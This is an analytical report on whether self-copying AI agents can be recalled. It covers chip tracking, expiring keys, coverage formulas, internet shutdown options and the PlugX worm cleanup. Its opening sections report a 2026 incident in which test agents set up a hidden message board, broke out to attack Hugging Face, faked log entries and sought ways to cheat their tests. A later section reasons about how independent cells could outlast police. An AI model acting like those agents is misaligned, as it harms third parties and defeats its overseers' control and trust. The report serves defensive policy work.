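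The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of developers losing control of a large group of AI agents. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws and had meant to keep them isolated. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on site for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mostly hoping to learn how to cheat on their tests.

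OpenAI took more than two months to recognise the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first known message for other agents on 12 May, and one of the company's teams saw some of this activity later that month. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed an internal system. The security team rebuilt the system, accidentally erasing the message board, but did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had set up another board. The rebuild was in effect a failed takedown, because the team had removed part of a network without knowing that the agents formed a network.

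The attack on Hugging Face began to wind down on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. Some agents continued attacking OpenAI's internal systems until an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, led the company to start stopping the test runs. OpenAI did not link the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. It later quarantined the weights of the main model involved.

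The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguishes breaking out from full escape. The agents clearly broke out, because they ran programs on Hugging Face's servers and on a rented server belonging to another company's customer. In a full escape, the model itself would also have run on compute outside OpenAI's control. No public evidence shows that it did. OpenAI reports no such copy but does not explicitly rule one out, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate the extent of the security breach. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, places this incident and two other recent ones at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control.

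The agents were acting on other companies' machines, but their model was running at OpenAI, so they stopped when their runs ended. If copies of the model had been running at Hugging Face, its staff would have had to find and remove them, and stopping the runs at OpenAI would not have helped. The incident is therefore reassuring about switching off agents that depend on their developer's compute, but it provides little evidence about recalling copies that run elsewhere.

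Investigators might have a lot of trouble finding out what copies had done. At least 7% of the roughly 1,300 agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some faked entries, though all the faked entries they found were small tests. The records were so long that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face if it had been running on these tests, but defenders could not read the reasoning of copies on strangers' machines.

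OpenAI found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them, a weakness that defenders might be able to use. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted permission. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop a transfer of private data. Defenders who could pose as a copy, much as CrowdStrike posed as part of Sality, might persuade other copies to stop or reveal their hosts. Nobody has tested this on escaped copies, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

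### Could separate cells outlast the police?

Some AI safety researchers think that rogue AI systems could survive a determined police effort to shut them down by splitting into dozens or hundreds of cells. Each cell would have its own hosts, money and security, so police who found one would learn little about the rest. They compare the cells to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments often fail to eliminate despite spending a great deal. The researchers claim only that some cells might survive, not that the cells would control much of the world's compute or be able to take over.

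The arithmetic supports them if the cells are independent. Suppose there are 100 cells and police have a 95% chance of finding each one within a year. They would miss five on average, and their chance of finding all 100 would be 0.6%. Suppose instead that each cell faces a constant risk of discovery, lasts one year on average, and starts no new cells. Police would then take a little over five years on average to find the last one.

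Cells running the same model may not be independent. They might choose similar hosting companies, tell similar lies to customers and make the same mistakes, so investigators who learned one cell's habits could look for the same habits elsewhere. Defenders of the argument reply that each cell would have enough skilled labour to develop its own methods. Cells could also make some choices at random, but without communicating they would struggle to check whether they were repeating one another's mistakes.

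Critics also argue that cells would have to choose between being useful and staying hidden, because doing more work would leave more traces. They add that it would probably be easier to stop cells from paying for compute than from earning money through crime. The other side points to the many graphics processors in private hands, and to companies that rent out powerful servers without checking who the customer is. Stricter checks would limit the cells' size but might not eliminate the smallest ones, especially if some countries didn't require such checks.

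Cells also have to replace those that police find, and founding a new cell links it to the old one. Suppose each cell founds an average of 1.5 others before police find it, so their number grows. If investigators could use payment and transfer records to trace and shut down 40% of new cells before they founded any of their own, each cell would leave an average of only 0.9 that survived to found others, and the population would shrink. A cell that never founded another would avoid this risk, but nothing would replace it when it failed.

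The criminal network Sality lasted 23 years, probably more because its operators were safe and their crimes modest than because the network was strong. Defenders succeeded once they made a serious attempt. CrowdStrike believes that the group behind Sality operates from the Bashkortostan region of Russia, and nobody has announced an arrest. Police have never had to search for AI cells with the resources they would devote to a threat to many lives. A few small, careful cells could plausibly last for years against an ordinary police effort.

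## Infrastructure that could make copies recallable

Police and security companies have had to find hijacked machines from the traces they happen to leave. Governments and companies could instead build ways to recall copies into the weights, the chips or the services that copies depend on. Parts of most such systems already exist, usually to prevent theft or smuggling. The table compares the main proposals.

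| Proposal | Who would operate it | Copies it could stop | State in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | The developer and the chip maker | Stolen copies of private models | Some chips can prove their identity, but models that run only on certain hardware are still an idea | Weights that are public or leak unencrypted |
| Expiring keys | The developer | The same copies, soon after renewals end | A proposal that uses existing parts | The same, plus copies that obtain keys through a customer's account |
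| Location reports | Chip makers, chip owners and export authorities | None directly, though they help investigators find hosts | A working tool on about 100,000 chips, and a US bill close to passing | What the chip is running |
| Renewable chip licences | The chip maker or a government | Any copy on a chip that loses its licence | A proposal | Copies on properly licensed chips |
| Identity checks and shared alerts | Companies that rent out compute | Copies that rent their hosts | Uneven checks, and no public alert system for AI copies | Hijacked machines |
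| Recognition of known weights | Model hubs and cloud companies | Copies that download or store their weights there | Hubs remove files after complaints | Private disks and disguised files |
| Automatic updates | Device makers | Copies that break in through known flaws | Standard on phones and computers, patchy on cheap devices | Abandoned devices and dishonest makers |

### Locking the weights

A developer can encrypt a model's weights and give the key only to approved chips. Each chip first has to prove what it is, a process called attestation. Nvidia already offers this as part of Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for monitoring data-centre chips. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, signs the measurements with a built-in certificate, and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. The service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A developer's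 server could release the key only after a pass, and the chip would decrypt the weights only inside its protected memory, so a thief who copied the file from a disk couldn't use it.

The tool supports attestation on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100. The arrangement also fails permanently once a decrypted copy of the weights gets out, because ordinary weights run on any suitable machine. Developers could avoid this if they could train models that work only on particular hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of that idea as low, which it defines as lacking even a functional prototype.

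Expiring keys would let the developer stop copies that nobody has found. Suppose a key works on only one chip and lasts a week. If the developer stopped issuing keys for a model, its copies could not start on new chips, and those already running would all stop within seven days. Tying each key to a chip matters because if a key worked anywhere and lasted 30 days, a population that doubled every three days could grow about a thousandfold before the key expired.

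Shorter-lived keys stop copies sooner but make the system more fragile. With one-hour keys, an outage of more than an hour at the developer's server would cut off every paying customer. Software companies have sold expiring licences for decades, but no leading AI developer has publicly described using expiring keys to make a model recallable.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends cryptographic authorisation enforced by hardware because it relies on mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. That is true of the encryption, but people still decide who gets a key, and an AI system could deceive them or break into the server that issues the keys. An agent that had taken over a customer's account might receive new keys whenever the customer did.

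### Chips that report where they are

Fleet Intelligence can also estimate a chip's location. According to TechInformed, which cites Reuters, the owner installs a program that measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. A smuggler could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answers, but could not make it seem closer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

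Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out) outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no starting date. The tool covers about 100,000 chips. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites an estimate that US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026. Even if every covered chip were a B300, the tool would cover only about 1.5% of that estimated production. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Alphabet reportedly has a similar system for the AI chips it designs for its own data centres.

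The US Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed this and related bills on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding them to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

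The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a physicist in Congress who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but it extended its own tool two weeks later, which makes Foster's account more believable. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, concedes that "no tool is foolproof".

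Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the law could take effect slowly. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would have a year to require basic measures and could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. It would have two years to assess stronger measures and, if it decided to require them, up to two more years to do so. Rehman also objects that predictable inspections give smugglers a chance to move the chips first.

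Even a strict version of the law would do little to recall AI copies, because it targets smuggling. It covers only chips that leave the United States, and Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres. A location signal also doesn't show what a chip is running, so a copy on a hijacked server would look normal as long as the server was where it should be. The most useful part for a recall may be a clause, mentioned by Rehman, that would let the Commerce Department record where every exported chip is and who uses it. Investigators could start their search from that record, but the clause is optional.

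Chips that need a renewable licence would be a much more powerful tool. Foster's original plan, as Reuters described it, included stopping chips from starting up without a valid export licence. Barnett suggests that governments require new chips to prove their location continually in order to function. Authorities could then stop everything on a smuggled or uncooperative cluster, including copies of open-weight models, which encrypting new weights would not affect. But the licence would apply to the chip, not the model, so a copy that had broken into a licensed server would keep running until somebody found it.

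### Cloud companies and model hubs

Governments have started to make cloud companies learn more about their customers, though the aim so far is to keep Chinese companies away from advanced chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, describes a US rule, in force since 19 November, that requires data centres abroad to have a licence to supply any company headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. To comply, data centres have to know who is renting. Faisal also relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before allocating chips to the neoclouds.

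The threshold is far too high to catch AI copies. An H100 rates at roughly 16,000 points, so 12 million points is about 750 H100s, which could hold more than 35 copies of Kimi K3. Copies spread over many small accounts would never come near it. A rule meant to find copies would need a limit low enough to cover a single server, which would force many more legitimate customers to identify themselves.

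Shared alerts would make each check more effective. Suppose an agent applies to ten cloud companies in turn, and each has a 30% chance of recognising it as suspicious. If the companies don't share alerts, the agent ends up with seven accounts on average. If they do, and all of them close the agent's accounts once one company detects it, the agent keeps its accounts only if all ten miss it, a less than 3% chance. This assumes that the other companies can recognise the same customer. The alerts would lose most of their benefit if the agent used a new stolen identity for each application, unless they also described how it behaved.

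Companies already exchange this kind of information about spam, payment fraud and botnets, so they could do the same for AI copies without much new technology. They would have to agree on what counts as evidence and how a wrongly accused customer can appeal. If one provider's mistake got a small company expelled from every large cloud at once, the company might go out of business before its appeal was decided.

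Model hubs could also search for known weights by comparing weight values as well as looking for exact copies of a file. This would catch many altered versions, since compression and light retraining leave most weights close to their original values. It would not catch a file that someone had encrypted before uploading.

Searching a cloud is harder, because the company would have to look at what its customers keep in memory. The protected memory that keeps a developer's weights safe from thieves also hides a customer's program from the cloud company, so an agent could hide by renting a machine that has it. Chips that prove they are running only approved models could prevent this. Barnett says research on this is at an early stage, and wants monitoring systems that could withstand attacks by a state.

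Recognizing a model's weights does little to help cloud companies find copies the AI made of itself while the model is legal, because lawful users have the same weights. Cloud companies could remove the model from every customer only if a government had banned it outright. For most open-weight models, they would therefore learn more from how an account behaves than from which model it runs.

### Updates for household devices

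Automatic security updates work against any copy that breaks in through a known flaw, regardless of its weights. They lower the copying rate b, and updates that restart the device also raise the removal rate m.

Phones and personal computers have installed updates automatically for years. Cheap routers, cameras and television boxes often don't, and their makers may stop producing updates soon after the sale. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on new devices of this kind since 2024. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for security updates, which must install automatically by default where suitable. Most of the Act's duties do not begin until December 2027. Neither law fixes the devices people already own.

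Updates also help only if the manufacturer is honest. A company like Videostrong, which ran a botnet on the television boxes it made, could use automatic updates to install whatever it wanted. Customs officers and online shops can keep such devices off the market more easily than anyone can repair them afterwards.

Internet providers could watch for the constant traffic between household devices that run a model together. Barnett suggests a similar search for training runs spread over several sites, but warns that competent adversaries might disguise the traffic. Providers could at least warn customers whose devices produced such traffic.

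### How much coverage is enough

Defenders do not have to close every host to stop a population from growing. Let c be the share of possible hosts that copies cannot use, because owners have patched them, providers have checked their customers, or chips refuse to run the weights. If copies choose targets at random and spend the same time on each, a share c of the attempts that used to succeed will now fail. Each copy then creates R × (1 − c) others on average before it is removed, and growth stops when this is below 1:

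c > 1 − 1/R

Defenders have to close more than 33% of hosts if R is 1.5, and more than 75% if R is 4. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out what share of people to vaccinate. Faster removal reduces the share of hosts that defenders need to close. Doubling the removal rate would lower an R of 4 to 2, and defenders would then have to close just more than half the hosts.

This coverage also protects against reseeding. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system might restart from dormant copies once people relax their controls. But if most hosts stayed closed, each restarted line of copies would tend to die out.

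In practice, the formula gives a minimum. It assumes that a failed attempt costs a copy as much time as a successful one, but an agent may be able to tell quickly that a machine is closed and move on. Let f be the time it spends on a failed attempt, as a share of the time it needs for a successful one. On average it now fails c/(1 − c) times for each success, so the time it needs for each new copy grows by a factor of 1 + f × c/(1 − c). Growth stops when this factor exceeds R, which gives:

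c > (R − 1)/(R − 1 + f)

If f is 1, this is the same condition as before. But if failures take a tenth as long as successes, the coverage needed rises from 33% to 83% for an R of 1.5, and from 75% to 97% for an R of 4. Measures that waste a copy's time, such as decoy machines that look open, therefore reduce the coverage needed.

Closing more hosts than the threshold requires may also fail to stop the copies, because they don't choose targets at random and the closed hosts are not evenly spread. Suppose R is 4, which makes the threshold 75%, and defenders have closed 80% of all hosts. If the other 20% are television boxes, and copies on the boxes mostly find other boxes, R among the boxes would still be about 4, and the population would grow until it occupied three-quarters of them.

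Coverage is likely to be uneven in this way. If the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI computing power closed all of it, and copies of a large model chose randomly among data-centre hosts, growth would stop for any R below about 3.4. This would not affect a small model running on people's home computers. Barnett and colleagues hope governments could leave consumer computers out of any monitoring, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses need very little compute. If small models soon become able to copy themselves, as Zhou and Freeman expect, that exemption would cover the machines that matter most. Barnett and colleagues also rate the technology for monitoring consumer hardware as low in readiness.

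### Chips already sold and weights already public

New controls mostly apply to new chips and new models. No law required AI chips sold by the end of 2025 to report their location. Barnett expects that new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips.

Rapid growth in chip production would help controls cover most computing power soon after they were introduced, but it would also make delay more harmful. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip had strong controls, older chips would provide only a tenth of the total after two years. Coverage would then be about 90%, more than the basic formula requires for an R of 4. But each year of delay would more than triple the computing power outside the controls. On the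 slowest schedule Rehman describes, the United States would not require stronger measures until about the end of 2030, by which time the total might have grown a hundredfold.

The older chips would also still exist, with room for hundreds of thousands of copies of K3, and an agent that knew which chips had controls would look for chips without them. Owners can add some protection to these older chips. Fleet Intelligence, for example, runs on Hopper chips, though without attestation. But somebody hiding a smuggled chip would not install it.

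Data centres eventually scrap their old chips, but nobody has to delete an old model's weights to use a new model. Encrypting next year's models would therefore not affect K3 or the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiment. If a model that is already public is enough for self-copying, developers can no longer control it through weights, and only measures that act on hosts, accounts and updates remain. If the serious harms need a much stronger model, developers can still lock that model before it leaves their servers.

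Barnett and colleagues therefore argue that governments must develop these systems before they need them, and that international tracking of AI hardware should begin soon. The argument is strongest for chips, where the harm from waiting is easy to calculate. It is weaker for expiring keys and approved-model checks, because a government that required an immature technology could leave millions of chips with the wrong controls built in.

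Gruetzemacher says preparation can turn a loss of control that would be impossible to reverse into one that is extremely costly to reverse. At best, the systems described here would probably do the same for self-copying, by reducing the number of machines people would have to search or switch off in an emergency.

### Objections

David Reber of Nvidia argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* against any control that could disable a chip remotely. He writes that such a switch would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers, and notes that Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. His example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting officials read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the backdoor made people distrust the system.

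The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that location signals are not a kill switch, because the software could neither slow a chip down nor turn it off. A chip moved to another country would keep working. This is a good defence of location signals, but it also means that they cannot stop an AI copy. Licences and expiring keys could, and Reber's objection applies almost fully to them. Governments could reduce the danger by exempting scanners and other small systems, and by requiring several independent parties to approve any shutdown. They could not remove it, because a system that can stop every rogue copy of a model can also stop every lawful one.

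Using several systems at once is a partial answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six possible layers of checks on whether countries keep to rules about large-scale AI development and deployment. Some layers rely on the chips and others on people, such as whistleblowers. Each layer is meant to be sufficient alone, so the others still work if one fails. If three independent checks each missed 20% of violations, all three would miss less than 1%. Although extra checks help catch violations, each extra off switch would give hackers one more way to shut down machines that ought to stay on.

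Foreign governments worry about who would control the switches. China's main cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia over its verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware, which adds that it is unclear whether Nvidia can disable a chip in a prohibited region. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch. It has also published the code of its monitoring program, which can read a machine's state but not change it, so customers can check what the program collects. That would not reassure a country that depended on American licences to keep its hospitals running. Such a country might buy chips elsewhere, though for now it would have few alternatives. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. But if foreign buyers came to fear American controls, they would have a strong reason to pay for rivals, and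 the controls would cover a smaller share of new chips.

A government could also misuse these systems at home. A register of who rents powerful computers would help police find AI copies, but it would also help them watch journalists and political opponents. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would expand governments' authority significantly. They reply that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures, if it were possible at all. That is persuasive only to people who already think a dangerous release is fairly likely, because anyone who thinks it remote would be accepting permanent surveillance to guard against an unlikely event.

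Locking model weights would restrict some open research, because scientists who study a model's internal workings need its weights and could do only what the developer permits. Barnett would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large clouds instead. Universities could still run experiments, but a few companies would control their access and prices. The best response is to lock only models that could do severe harm, but someone would have to recognise a dangerous model before its developer publishes it. Automatic updates and fraud alerts would barely burden researchers, and they also work against copies whose weights are already public.

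## Collateral cost, jurisdiction and political will

A government could have the technical means to recall AI copies and still decide not to use them. The recall might do too much damage, many of the computers running the copies might be abroad, or voters might object. So whether the spread is irreversible in practice depends partly on what people would give up to reverse it.

### When a recall is worth the damage

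Let H be the harm that the copies will do if nobody acts and the threat is as serious as officials fear. Let q be the probability that it is that serious, p the probability that a recall would prevent the harm, and D the damage that the recall itself would do. Officials who weighed only these things would act if:

q × p × H > D

Suppose the copies might do $1 trillion of harm, the warning has a 20% chance of being right, and a recall has a 30% chance of working. The recall is then justified if it causes less than $60 billion of collateral damage. Confirming the warning would raise that limit to $300 billion, but the copies would keep spreading during the investigation. If the delay cut the recall's chance of working to 5%, the limit would be $50 billion, and officials would have less reason to act than before, even though they were now certain of the threat.

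A drastic recall also has to be better than a milder one. If closing suspicious accounts had a 25% chance of preventing the same confirmed harm, a recall with a 30% chance would prevent only $50 billion more harm on average, so officials should accept at most $50 billion more damage from the recall than from closing the accounts.

The formula leaves out how the damage is divided among countries. A country with 2% of the world's economy might bear all the damage from shutting down its own networks and receive about 2% of the benefit. Each government would then have a reason to wait for the others to act.

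### Three drastic options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It considers these options only for use against an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, told a reporter for Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people propose "wild options" without considering whether they would work.

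The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its peak, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be built in ways that block much of it. Each pulse would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

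The pulses could wreck power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer adds that the attack would have to weaken the AI more than it weakened people's ability to fight it. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover sooner than people who had lost electricity and telephones. He concludes that the option may not be viable, and that authorities who knew where the copies were would do better to cut the power to those data centres.

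A second option is to shut down the internet, so that copies could not spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- **Routing.** The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing which addresses they can reach. This would make nearly all of the internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States.
- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve shut their servers down, most lookups would fail after about a day. But an AI could use numerical addresses directly, so people might suffer more than the copies.
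- **Physical connections.** Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks meet, and important groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private networks would still carry some.

Banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all depend on the internet, so a long shutdown would do enormous damage, which would grow every day. The shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and erase the copies, and organise that work without the internet. If a shutdown stopped all copying, and 10,000 copies kept disappearing at a rate of 0.2 per copy per day, the lower rate in the earlier examples, the expected number would take 46 days to fall to one.

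Slowing the internet might be a better tradeoff than switching it off, because payments and emergency messages need far less capacity than a weights file. If networks limited every connection to 1 megabit per second, sending Kimi K3's weights would take about 144 days. A 2-gigabyte model would take less than five hours, so the limit would do little to stop small models from spreading.

Vermeer's third option is to send software after the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the copies and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But to win, the hunter might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too. Because the vermin would also be self-copying, people might need another recall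 to get rid of them. Their makers could build in an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

Vermeer thinks such software is more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls it highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and planning for it together. This is good evidence that the United States could not carry out a recall alone at short notice, but much weaker evidence that a recall is impossible, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures and any that would need lengthy negotiations with other countries.

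### Starting with smaller steps

Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response. The mildest isolates particular systems and affects at most one data centre. The next shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network. The most severe cuts off electricity and industrial production, which could interrupt the supply of food, water and medicine to billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent threat to human control of the world, and would normally require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level.

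Steps like these let officials act on a doubtful warning without risking the economy. If the copies turn out to be harmless, a company has lost some computing time. Some of the smaller steps could be automatic, like the trading halts on stock exchanges after a sharp fall. In an attack by a hostile AI, however, officials would have to keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

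The middle step works only if the copies are on machines that authorities can find and control. Shutting down a cloud company's data centres would not remove copies on television boxes. To remove those, officials might have to choose between cleaning the boxes one at a time and disrupting the networks that whole cities use.

Governments can also reduce the damage in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people will get through it. Such preparation lowers D in the formula even if officials learn nothing more about the AI.

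### Cleaning privately owned computers

The removal of PlugX, an abandoned USB worm, shows how police can delete a program from computers whose owners don't know they have it. In 2023, before the removal, Sekoia acquired the internet address that the worm's copies contacted. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that the address cost $7 and that, over six months, it received requests from 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries.

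The worm had a built-in command that made it delete itself. Sekoia could have sent this command to every infected computer that made contact, but according to The Record, its researchers worried about the legal consequences. They left the decision to national authorities.

In the United States, a federal rule allows one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* explains how the FBI used this rule against a worm. French police had gained access to the server that the worm contacted. When an infected computer made contact, the server would request its internet address and, if the computer was in the United States, send a command to delete the worm. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect the owner's files.

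The Justice Department obtained nine warrants in a row, the first in August 2024. The last expired on 3 January 2025, and that month the department announced that the operation had removed the worm from about 4,258 US computers and networks. Internet providers told the owners only afterwards, because early publicity might have led the hackers to change the worm.

The operation was lawful and careful, but it was far from a complete recall. At least 45,000 US internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The number of infected computers was probably lower, since one computer can use several addresses, but in December 2024 the FBI still believed that numerous US machines were infected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that Sekoia had also found a way to clean connected USB drives, but that the international campaign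 mainly used the simpler, less intrusive command. An infected drive in a drawer could therefore bring back the worm, much as a stored copy could bring back an AI.

American investigators have sought to use the same power in other cases. The Justice Department (2021) applied for permission to remove hackers' back doors from private email servers. The department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* concerns a botnet of routers in homes and small offices. A judge asked to approve removing AI copies from hijacked computers would therefore have precedents to follow.

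But AI copies would be harder to remove than PlugX. They would probably have no built-in delete command and no server that they all contacted, so police might have to break into each host. That would put the owner's files at greater risk, and a judge might refuse to allow it. The rule also covers only computers that someone has damaged without authorisation. It suits cases where a copy has hijacked a computer, but probably not those where the copy has rented and paid for a server or the owner is happy to run it. Police would need other legal powers for those cases.

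The operation would also have been too slow for copies that doubled every few days, because the first warrant came about 11 months after the earliest contacts the FBI counted.

### Hosts in other countries

The PlugX server could have sent the delete command to infected computers anywhere in the world, but the FBI's warrants covered only those in the United States. Other governments had to decide for themselves whether to remove the worm. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the worm, and ten did so. The campaign sent delete commands to 5,539 internet addresses, whereas Sekoia had earlier seen 90,000 to 100,000 infected addresses a day.

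The response was poor given how easy the task was technically. The command already existed, and Sekoia had built a website where officials could choose which networks to clean. Much of the difficulty was legal. But a recall doesn't need equal help from every country. About 15 countries had more than 80% of the infections, according to Security Affairs, so a small group of governments could have dealt with most of them.

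Removing most AI copies might not be enough if they spread quickly. A population that doubled every three days could recover from an 80% loss in a week, so the 15 countries would have to keep blocking or removing copies arriving from other countries for as long as those countries did nothing.

A government might refuse to help remove the copies because it earns money from the companies that host them, or because it is pleased that the copies are mostly attacking its rivals. It might also suspect that a removal program supplied by the United States is a way to spy on its computers. Even in countries with cooperative governments, some hosting companies ignore complaints, and a few advertise this to attract criminals.

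Other countries could respond by blocking traffic from these hosts or freezing the hosting companies' money. Blocking might protect their own computers, but the copies would keep running. If that was not enough, they could hack the hosts or attack the buildings that house them. Gruetzemacher recognises that governments dealing with a global spread must either coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty. Attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be reasonable only if the copies were more dangerous than the war it might start, and few populations of copies would be that dangerous.

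### Dependence and delay

British officials once asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut describes six properties that make this difficult. A system may gain power too fast for people to react, or without their noticing. It may have no single point of failure. People may depend on it, it may be able to defend itself, and it may expand by copying itself. One or two of these may be enough to make it hard to unplug. Self-copying is the last of the six, and it also makes a system more robust, because losing one copy no longer matters much.

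A system that people depend on is hard to unplug because anyone who would lose from a shutdown has a reason to oppose it. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" doing the unplugging would be. He expects the first serious resistance to come from people's dependence on AI, which may be as much emotional as economic. Some people may see an AI as a friend and object to its deletion for the AI's sake. Sourbut thinks concern for the welfare of current systems is probably misplaced, but admits that nobody knows.

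Few people would object to deleting a copy that was stealing their computing power, but nearly everyone depends on the networks and data centres it might use. A copy that ran a useful business would have customers to defend it. A government trying to recall an open-weight model would also face people who had downloaded it lawfully, had no trouble with it and saw no reason to delete it.

Barnett expects society's dependence on AI to make restrictions politically harder to impose, and he expects AI companies to lobby against them. He is writing about limits on developing new AI, and he hopes to reduce opposition by letting people keep using existing systems. Officials attempting a recall cannot always make that concession, because the existing system may be the one they need to stop.

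Slow harm also weakens the case for a recall. Suppose copies steal $50 million a month, and a recall would cost $5 billion and have a 50% chance of stopping them. The recall would be worth its cost only if the thefts would otherwise continue for more than 200 months, or nearly 17 years. A government could reasonably leave the copies alone and spend the money on fraud prevention. It would regret this if the losses then grew quickly, because there would probably be more copies to remove by then.

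Officials may also not know whether they are dealing with a rogue AI or a foreign state. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at RAND in which participants played senior advisers to the US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants who suspected China considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, participants wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, and preparing for conflict by mistake might have started a war with the country whose help it needed.

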